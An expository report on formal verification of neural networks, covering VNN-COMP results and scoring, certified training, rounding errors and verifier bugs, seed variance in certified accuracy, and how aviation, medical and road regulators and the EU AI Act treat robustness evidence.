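None of the guarantees for MRI came from a general-purpose verifier, a program that accepts many kinds of network and specification. The best evidence of what such programs can do comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition that includes the ACAS Xu properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 instances.

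### Rules and scoring

Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, mostly between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. A tool can prove that the network meets the specification, return a counterexample or give no answer. Ladner and colleagues explain that a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has a better than 93.75% chance of being right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080.

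The organisers seldom know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers check the counterexample by running the network on it. If it is valid, the proof is wrong. A false proof goes unpenalised if no tool finds a counterexample.

One entry, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that the specification holds if these outputs stay within the limits. It never computes a guaranteed bound, and its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still got credit for 204 of them in the 24-benchmark regular track and lost points for only two wrong answers, so a good score doesn't show that a tool's answers are proofs.

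### What the tools solved

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, won the competition, as it has every year since 2021. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the track's instances concern small text classifiers with 30 inputs. It settled all of these and 91% of the rest. The table gives its results on the benchmarks closest to navigation and vision.

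| Benchmark | Task | Inputs that vary | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice for aircraft | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| LinearizeNN | Steering a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 100% |
| cGAN | Distance to a car in a generated picture | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 95% |
| Adaptive cruise control | Following another car | Not stated | 50 | 34 | 16 | 100% |
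| MetaRoom | Recognising objects from a moving camera | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying ImageNet photographs | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| YOLO | Detecting objects | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 92% |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying small photographs | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying small pictures | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | Classifying signs with binarized networks | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
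| Certified training | Classifying small pictures | 3,072 or more | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63% |
| Vision transformers | Classifying CIFAR-10 pictures | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |

Tools do best on the navigation tasks, where few inputs vary. The taxiing network in LinearizeNN contains the picture generator that Sydney Katz and colleagues built, so the verifier varies four numbers instead of a whole picture. Nine tools settled all 60 instances.

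A large network isn't always hard to verify. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved every specification for it, though some let only one pixel change. MetaRoom's near-perfect score also depends on tiny perturbations, such as camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a working robot would shake more than that.

The share of instances a tool solves does not measure how often a network is robust. For CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, the proposers removed pictures on which plain CROWN could already prove robustness, which makes the benchmarks harder. For the transformers, they also removed pictures that a strong attack could break, so a tool that always answered "proved" would be hard to catch. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, got credit for proofs on all 200 transformer instances, compared with 123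 for α,β-CROWN. ACT may be better at transformers, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

### Why there are no medical images

None of the 30 benchmarks involves a medical image. One set of text instances, called "Medical", concerns questions people ask a medical chatbot. Tumlin and colleagues state that exact verification fails for segmentation of large images.

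Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard implementations keep all the weights and all the matrices used for bounding on one graphics processor. They tried two ways to spread the load over two processors:

- Splitting both the weights and the bounding matrices halved the peak memory for a network with one very wide layer, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, the program had to use interval bounds for some of the inner layers. With six layers, the final bounds moved by up to 792, far too much to be useful for comparing class scores.
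- Splitting only the stored weights, and reassembling one layer at a time, left the bounds identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks. With this method they completed a proof for one of the competition's CIFAR-100 networks.

During branch and bound, however, the slopes that the verifier adjusts for each ReLU take up most of the memory, and the second method doesn't split them. The verifier can choose separate slopes for each output it bounds. A CIFAR-10 classifier needs bounds on nine margins, one for each wrong class. Verifying the outline of a lung in a 512 by 512 X-ray takes at least one bound for each of 262,144 pixels, and a second graphics processor wouldn't make up for that difference.

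### Training networks for proof

Certified training makes networks easier to verify by including the verifier's bounds in the training itself. The networks in the competition's certified-training benchmark use a method called MTL-IBP, which minimises a mixture of two errors:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The first term is the network's error on the most harmful picture an attack finds in the ball. The second is the error that interval bound propagation can't rule out. The true worst-case error lies between them. A larger *α* gives a network that is easier to verify but usually less accurate.

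Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. This verifier is complete, so it left a picture undecided only when it ran out of time. The last column adds the share of undecided pictures to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

| Pictures and L-infinity radius | Network | Correct on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
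|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate on unaltered images but has a lower certified accuracy. Its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, so it may still be the more robust of the two, but nobody can tell until a verifier settles the undecided images.

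Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 ran out of time after 1,000 seconds each, and these timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck for this kind of research, because a more robust network is of limited use if the proofs take too much computing. The competition's 60 instances come from these tasks and include 18 that had timed out in his runs. With an average of six minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

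### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Attack tests give much higher accuracy at 8/255 than the certified 35.5%. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified about 74% of test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a record at the time.

Loose bounds at the time of the proof explain little of this gap of roughly 38 points. The verifier left only 1.3% of pictures undecided for the certified network, so even a perfect verifier couldn't raise that network's certified accuracy above 36.8%. At least 37 points come from the difference between the networks. The certified network misclassifies 43% of unaltered pictures, and the verifier found counterexamples for another 20%.

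Loose bounds do much more damage through training. Training a network to have interval bounds tight enough for a proof at 8/255 restricts it so much that it loses accuracy on ordinary images. The network that scored 74% was trained without this restriction, but it has no comparable proof, and a better attack could lower its score. A developer at this radius has to choose between a poor network whose robustness is known almost exactly and a much better one whose true robustness could be well below the published number.

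The choice is easier at 2/255. The standard network keeps 83.5% accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the verifier proves it robust on 66% of the test set. Pictures with a real counterexample make up at least 10.9 points of the 17.5-point gap, and pictures on which the verifier ran out of time make up at most 6.6.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verifiers prove results for exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so starting with 16,777,216, adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Two programs that add up the same network's weighted inputs in a different order can therefore produce slightly different scores.

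Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show how this can invalidate a correct proof. Some networks use the function SoftSign, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which never decreases as *x* rises. In 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does:

- For *x* = 15, the program computes 15/16 = 0.9375.
- For *x* = 15.00000286, the program has to add 1. Above 16, 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as below it, so the sum rounds up to about 16.0000038. The larger denominator reduces the result to 0.93749994.

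The mathematical function SoftSign provably never decreases, but a program that computes it can return a smaller output for a larger input. Manino and colleagues checked 115 properties of this kind, each true of the ideal function, and found that 29 fail in 32-bit arithmetic.

An error in the seventh digit can change a network's answer only when two scores are almost equal. Such cases are more common in verification than in ordinary use. If a developer looks for the largest radius within which a verifier can prove robustness, the search ends where the lower bound on the margin is barely above zero, so rounding can change its sign. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard published an efficient search for counterexamples to false robustness claims caused by rounding.

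An engineer could avoid the problem by verifying the program that will run in the car or the scanner. Manino and colleagues tested eight verifiers for ordinary software on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so more than a fifth of the answers they gave were wrong. These results don't measure the tools in VNN-COMP, which work on a mathematical description of the network. Some of those tools do allow for rounding; PyRAT's developers, for example, say its bounds remain sound under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

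### Near misses that count as counterexamples

Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that missed the specification's conditions for a counterexample by less than a fixed tolerance. For example, a network that returns its input unchanged satisfies the specification that inputs from 0 to 1 give outputs of at most 1. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could receive credit for submitting 1.00005 as a counterexample, even though that input is outside the allowed range.

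In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted set. A counterexample is valid, and refutes any proof, if its output violates the specification exactly. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample can't be used to refute another tool's proof.

This compromise lets contradictory answers earn points. In the cruise-control benchmark, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, covering all 50 instances. PyRAT and the overall runner-up, Vibecheck, each got credit for 17 counterexamples, and no tool lost points. The organisers must therefore have credited both a proof and a counterexample for at least one instance, probably because of the new tolerance rule. An engineer would have to examine that case separately, and might sensibly treat a controller that close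 to its limit as having failed.

### Bugs in verifiers

The organisers recorded 1,135 wrong answers in the regular track. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 of them, partly because of a bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. The published totals don't separate invalid counterexamples from false proofs. Invalid counterexamples do little harm because anyone can detect them by running the network, but false proofs are more dangerous because there is no such quick check.

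The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench to test whether verifiers produce false proofs. It contains 60 instances, some with planted counterexamples that attacks such as PGD are unlikely to find. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic tool, relies on PGD for its counterexamples and found none of the planted ones. α,β-CROWN answered all 60 instances but got one wrong, and lost first place on the benchmark as a result. NeuralSAT answered 35, eight of them incorrectly.

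Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe how badly a bug can mislead users. They examined a published certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues that uses Lipschitz bounds. For every pair of classes, it computes a limit *L<sub>ij</sub>* on how fast the difference between their scores can change. If class *j* has the highest score, the certifier guarantees the answer within an L2 distance *ε* when

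$$f_j(x)-f_i(x)>\varepsilon L_{ij}\qquad\text{for every other class }i$$

The rule is correct, but a bug in the program made *L<sub>ij</sub>* far too small for layers with tiny weights. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next. This left the network's answers practically unchanged, but the certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test pictures. A dishonest supplier could use this trick to sell a fragile network with a high certified accuracy.

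Another bug made the certifier accept any picture whose scores were all equal, whatever the radius. Fixing both bugs would still leave a flaw in the method. To compute *L<sub>ij</sub>*, the program needs the maximum factor by which each layer's matrix *M* can stretch a vector. It estimated this factor by power iteration, which starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies it by *M*<sup>T</sup>*M* and measures how much *M* stretches the result. The estimates approach the maximum from below, so the certified radius comes out slightly too large. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, the maximum is 2, but the estimates starting from (1, 1) begin 1.58, 1.96.

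### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. They proved that whenever the program returns "certified", the specification of robustness holds. The program uses exact fractions, so rounding can't affect its calculations, and it replaces power iteration with a method that approaches the answer from above. For the same matrix, the new method gives 2.24, then 2.03, then 2.001.

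On a handwritten-digit network at radius 0.3, the new certifier guaranteed the answer for 95.74% of test pictures, compared with 95.76% for the unverified certifier, so the extra rigour reduced precision very little. The share of pictures that withstood attacks was 1.72 percentage points higher than the share the new certifier could guarantee, so the bounds are tight. After a one-off calculation of the limits, each new answer takes about 8 milliseconds to certify.

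The certifier's main restriction is that it handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add to their weighted sums. On CIFAR-10, such a network reached only 57.7% accuracy and a certified accuracy of 35.95% at an L2 radius of 0.141, against 78.1% for the best unverified result that Tobler and colleagues cite. The one-off calculation took hours. The proof treats the network as a function on real numbers, so it doesn't cover rounding errors that occur when the network itself runs.

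### A verifier written largely by an AI model

Vibecheck came second in both tracks. In the regular track, it settled 3,108 instances with no recorded wrong answers. It came first on SoundnessBench, with 53 correct answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers and co-wrote the study of unsafe ACAS Xu encounters.

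This is good evidence, but it doesn't establish that Vibecheck is sound. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 1,182 specifications in the regular track, and Vibecheck lost no points for reporting a proof of any of them. If those were a random sample of false specifications, the rule of three would limit Vibecheck's rate of false proofs to about one in 400. But they include only specifications whose counterexamples another tool could find, and the dangerous cases are those whose counterexamples no tool can find. Many of the benchmarks are also several years old, so developers can correct a tool until it gets the known instances right, while errors may remain on networks unlike them. The bug with tiny weights, which was in code written by people, was an error of this kind.

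While verifying a network, a tool can also run it on random inputs and check that every unit's value lies within its computed bounds, as ACT does. This takes little extra compute. Any value outside its bounds proves that there is a bug, but the test can easily miss a slightly wrong bound because random inputs seldom produce values near the extremes.

Requiring the tool to write out its proof would be safer. For the two-unit network ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), the proof would contain the upper line (*z* + 1)/2 for each unit. A small separate program could confirm that this line is never below the ReLU between −1 and 1, and that the two lines add up to 1. With branch and bound, the proof would also list the splits and give the lines for each branch. Engineers could write that checker with exact fractions and prove it correct, as Tobler and colleagues did with their certifier. Whether a person or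 an AI model had written the verifier would then not matter. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal of the competition. The proofs for hard instances could be very large.

### Certified accuracy is an estimate

Certified accuracy is a share of test images, so it varies with the test set, even though the proof for each image involves no sampling. The 66.0% certified accuracy at 2/255 is based on 10,000 images, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. With 100 images, the margin would be about nine points.

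The result also depends on the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks, differing only in their seeds, to recognize handwritten digits. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on each with the same 100 test images.

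| L-infinity radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation across the ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Le and Cao also trained ten networks to recognise frost in pictures of Mars. The certified share of these networks had a standard deviation of 11.8 points at one radius and about 5 to 6 points at the others. Le and Cao surveyed eleven papers that announced improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points. None reported a confidence interval, and Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are unconvincing.

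The 28.9-point figure exaggerates how much the networks differ. The average share certified falls by 59 points between radius 0.006 and radius 0.008, so a small change in a network's typical certified radius changes its share at 0.007 a lot. At that slope, 28.9 points correspond to about 0.001 in radius, or a quarter of one brightness level, and two networks that far apart could be equally useful.

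The study is also small, covering ten seeds, one four-layer network design and 100 pictures per network. Each proof was limited to five minutes, and a picture that needed longer counted as uncertified, so part of the variation may come from how hard the networks are to verify. Most importantly, the networks were trained conventionally, while the papers in the survey mostly report on methods that train for robustness, which may vary much less from seed to seed. Le and Cao's request that researchers report the spread across seeds is reasonable, but we can't tell from their numbers which of the published improvements are real.

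A developer who plans to release one network can certify that network, regardless of what other seeds would have produced. Le and Cao object that choosing the best of several seeds may not help on new pictures. They split their 100 pictures into halves and compared how the networks did on each. For the digits, the correlation between halves was at least 0.97, so the best network on one half was also good on the other. For the Mars pictures, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. Halves of 50 pictures may be too small to rank networks that differ by about six points. A developer could avoid the problem by choosing a seed on one set of pictures and measuring the certified accuracy on another.

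## What regulators of aircraft, cars and imaging devices ask for

As of December 2026, none of the main rules for aircraft, cars or imaging devices requires a worst-case guarantee for a neural network. Aviation regulators come closest, because they ask developers in their guidance to verify that small input changes have small effects, and they accept proof as one way to do so. Medical regulators rely mainly on clinical statistics, while road regulators rely on a mix of tests, safety cases and crash reports.

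### Aviation: objectives without a prescribed method

Approval of ordinary aircraft software depends on two checks that reveal little about a neural network. Cofer (2023) explains why in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, from the viewpoint of Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer. The first check traces every piece of code to a requirement, but no single weight in a network corresponds to one. The second measures how much of the code the tests run. A network runs almost all its code on every input, so a few tests can reach 100% coverage without showing how the network behaves on other inputs.

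The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a replacement called learning assurance. Developers define the network's operational design domain, show that their data represent it, and check the trained network. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in 2024, sets objectives for this check, such as to "perform and document the verification of the stability of the trained model". A developer could try to meet this objective with a proof, or with tests and a statistical argument. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

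The concept paper is guidance, but EASA has begun to turn it into rules. According to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), EASA published its first proposal on 10 November 2025. It covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft of Issue 03, which extends the concept paper to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

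The industry's own standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart, SAE, are writing it under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The working group's page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

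Cofer's outline of the draft as it stood in 2023 includes three checks for unintended behaviour. In the outline, "stability" means what verification researchers call local robustness.

| Term in the 2023 draft | Inputs it concerns |
|---|---|
| Generalization | New inputs inside the operational design domain, between the training examples |
| Stability | Small changes around the training examples |
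| Robustness | Inputs near the edge of the operational design domain |

An avionics supplier could therefore demonstrate "robustness" in this sense with tests at extreme speeds or temperatures, without any evidence about small changes an attacker makes to the input.

### The bearing monitor

EASA and Collins tried using proofs as evidence for approval in a joint project, ForMuLA, which ended in 2023. The test case was a convolutional network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Its input is a recent window of condition indicators, measurements that reflect wear. Ground crews use its estimate to plan maintenance.

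Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, turned requirements for this estimator into specifications. For a stability property, write *f(x)* for the estimated life and *B* for the permitted changes around a window *x*:

$$\forall x'\in B:\quad |f(x')-f(x)|\le\varepsilon$$

Suppose the network predicts 200 hours, the indicators may each change by 1%, and *ε* is 10 hours. A proof then shows that no combination of those changes moves the estimate outside 190 to 210 hours. Ground crews would know that sensor noise within 1% can't make them replace the bearing much too early or too late.

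A monotonicity property limits the direction in which the output may move when an input changes. For a bearing, signs of heavier wear should never lengthen the predicted life. This property is useful because it can be checked without knowing the true answer. Nobody knows exactly how long a working bearing will last, but an estimate that rises as the bearing wears out is wrong. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau et al., 2024) applies the same idea to a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. For instance, a heavier aircraft should not get a shorter estimate if everything else stays the same.

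Ideally, these properties would hold for every possible window. Kirov and colleagues reduced that global claim to local claims, one around each test point. They checked the local claims with a verifier and a simulation-based search for counterexamples.

The local claims cover very little of the input space. If a window held only 100 numbers and each could vary over 2% of its range, one neighbourhood would cover 0.02<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>−170</sup>, of the possible inputs. This exaggerates the problem, since no bearing produces most of those inputs. But extending the result to new bearings still depends on how well the test points represent them. Kirov and colleagues leave evidence for this extension, and a bound on its error, to future work.

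The proofs would therefore make up one part of an approval file, addressing EASA's objective on stability, while statistical methods address the quality of the data. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help to meet "a set of key certification objectives". The agency recommends no particular tool and says that the methods need to scale better. ForMuLA was a demonstration on a maintenance aid, not the approval of a system that flies an aircraft. Kirov and Rollini (2024) released the network and its properties in *Benchmark* so that other researchers could test their verifiers on them.

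### Which aircraft systems could pass

Cofer proposes to start with two groups of networks. The first contains networks whose failure would have only minor consequences. A developer could test these as black boxes and provide little evidence about unintended behaviour. The second contains networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs. These could perform even the most critical functions if the developer uses formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data to justify the claim that they have no unintended behaviour.

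Neural networks that process camera images fall into neither group when their failure could be serious. Cofer wrote in 2023 that complex networks could not yet meet the objectives. Verifiers have since handled much larger networks, but mostly for very small changes to an image.

A developer can also limit the harm a network could do instead of proving that it behaves well. Cofer describes a collision avoidance network from Boeing that Collins checked with a verifier called Marabou. The network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres, as intended. But the verifier found cases where the network failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. In a related flight demonstration, a monitor assessed the network's plan alongside one from a conventional backup planner and could switch between them.

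With this design, engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup rather than the neural network, and they can write both as ordinary software. But the monitor needs the other aircraft's position, which the intruder broadcast by radio in the demonstration. If the monitor had to find the intruder with a camera, it would probably need a neural network too.

### Imaging devices: what one authorisation contains

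The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises most imaging software after comparing it with a similar device already on the market. If no such device exists, the FDA reviews the new one on its own and sets rules for those that follow. It did this in 2018 for IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting them.

The evidence for accuracy came from a trial of 900 diabetic patients at ten primary-care sites. Of these, 819 had both a result from the device and a reference diagnosis.

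| Patients | Number | Correct results | Share correct | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With more than mild disease | 198 | 173 | 87.4% | 82% to 92% |
| Without it | 621 | 556 | 89.5% | 87% to 92% |

This is statistical assurance about patients like those in the trial. The trial also tested the device with the staff who would use it, and a proof about the network alone cannot cover that use.

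In the FDA's evidence, robustness means consistent results across operators and cameras. The public summary for IDx-DR includes a precision study that measures how often the result changes when the same patients are imaged repeatedly. The rule the FDA then wrote for retinal diagnostic software requires clinical data on variation due to "both the user and the image acquisition device used". It also requires tests under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals.

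Neither the trial nor the rule covers an attacker who adds noise computed to cause errors. Finlayson and colleagues' retinal network failed completely under PGD, although it could have performed well in a clinical trial. Leaving out such attacks is defensible if nobody can alter a photograph between the camera and the software, but then trust in the diagnosis depends partly on the security of that connection.

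### Cybersecurity and planned changes

Since 2023, American law has required makers of connected medical devices to provide "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends that they model likely threats and run penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the device. A manufacturer could include PGD in these tests to measure empirical robustness. It could also defend the file instead of the network, for example with the digital fingerprint that Finlayson and colleagues proposed.

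The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. Its list of threats includes inputs deliberately altered to make a model err. The agency recommends reporting performance for relevant groups of patients and types of equipment, with estimates of uncertainty, but it does not ask for a certified radius. FDA guidance documents, whether draft or final, "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

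A clinical trial tests one version of the software, so updates raise the same difficulty as new software in a driverless fleet. The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects they might have. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

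Suppose a company wants to retrain its network on images from a new scanner. The plan could require a fresh test on 500 diseased patients and allow the release only if the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the network detects, is at least 85%. With 500 patients the margin is about three percentage points, so the network would have to detect roughly 88% of them. The company could also add a threshold for certified accuracy to the plan, which would work well because the company could recompute certified accuracy for every version without recruiting patients.

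For devices sold in the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation also requires software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use" and manufacturers to support their claims with clinical evidence. It does not specify whether a mathematical proof could be part of the evidence for repeatability.

### Road vehicles: arguments, tests and a formula

Carmakers already use ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning components, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a network misreading a shadow. Ghalan and colleagues observe that such standards assume engineers can list the ways a system might fail, and that the best-performing end-to-end networks are the hardest to analyse in this way.

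ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument that each component meets its safety requirements. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and its operation, along with measurements in service to check whether the argument still holds. UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark for safety. Developers could include a proof in either argument, but neither document requires one. Ghalan and colleagues describe current practice as repeated testing and patching, after which companies assemble the results into a safety case.

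These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which contain no general driving test for automated systems. NHTSA acts mostly after deployment, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. States can add conditions, as California did when it ordered Waymo off its freeways.

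Elsewhere, regulators examine the system before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. They must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and for some situations the regulation defines "preventable" mathematically. If a slower car cuts in, the system has to avoid a collision whenever

$$\mathrm{TTC}>\frac{v}{2\times 6}+0.35$$

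TTC is the time to collision in seconds as the other car enters the lane, and *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time margin needed to remove that difference by braking at 6 metres per second squared. The second term allows for delay. If the car ahead is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The rule also assumes that the other car keeps a constant speed and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds.

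This is a worst-case specification, because it applies to every cut-in that meets the conditions. But regulators check it with track tests, road tests and an audit of the manufacturer's documents, which can cover only some of those cut-ins. A verifier could try to prove that a controller meets the specification when it receives exact distances and speeds, much as CORA did for adaptive cruise control. A proof for a controller that uses camera images would again need a precisely defined set of images.

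The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles add an indicative target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets this target. At 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, almost three times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. A new manufacturer can't produce such a record before approval, so it has to rely on simulation, scenario tests and analysis.

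Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares systems with "careful and competent human drivers". This benchmark is stricter than the human average used in Waymo's crash comparison, but harder to measure.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of these laws to mention adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Developers must declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

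Article 15 does not specify a perturbation set, a required share of robust inputs or a method of proof. A developer could try to show an "appropriate level" of robustness with attack tests, a clinical trial or a certificate. The Act instructs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. If a developer follows an official harmonised standard, its system is presumed to comply, so much of what Article 15 requires in practice will depend on those standards.

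The EU AI Act applies differently to the three sectors. Medical devices that need an outside assessment, which include most diagnostic software, come directly under the high-risk requirements. For aircraft and cars, the Commission instead has to take those requirements into account when it writes rules under the existing aviation and vehicle laws, which is why EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act. In December 2025 the Commission proposed applying the requirements to medical devices in a similarly indirect way.

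The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A hospital that buys a diagnostic network in December 2026 therefore can't assume the network's developer has had to comply with Article 15.

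### A standard for proofs

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is an international standard on formal methods for the robustness of neural networks. It explains how to state a property, choose a method and carry out the analysis. The properties include stability (whether the output stays the same when the input changes) and reachability (which states a system can enter over several steps).

The standard gives regulators and developers a common vocabulary but leaves them to choose the domain and the acceptable result. One developer could follow it by proving stability within an L-infinity ball of half a brightness level, and another by proving stability over a range of fog densities measured on real roads. Both proofs could be valid, but a road regulator would learn far more from the second.

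Aviation offers a precedent for accepting proofs without requiring them. Since 2011, a supplement to its main software standard has let developers of conventional software use formal analysis in place of some tests. Under a similar arrangement for neural networks, developers who can produce a proof could skip some tests, and others could use different methods. But a developer with a fragile network could then choose a method that doesn't involve searching for the worst case.

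### Should certificates be mandatory?

Supporters of a requirement can argue that writing a specification makes engineers decide explicitly what behaviour is acceptable. The ACAS Xu properties led to a dispute about whether "clear of conflict" should ever be the worst-scoring advice for a distant intruder. To certify their steering networks, Ghalan and colleagues had to work out how much steering error a 3.5-metre lane allows. Developers can run thousands of tests without stating such decisions, and a regulator who sees only the pass rate can't easily challenge those decisions.

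Evidence from attacks also goes out of date. A regulator who approves a network because no attack succeeded may have to reassess it when someone publishes a better attack. A correct proof stays valid as long as the network and the specification don't change. Requiring certificates would also give companies a reason to pay for better verifiers and for networks that are easier to verify.

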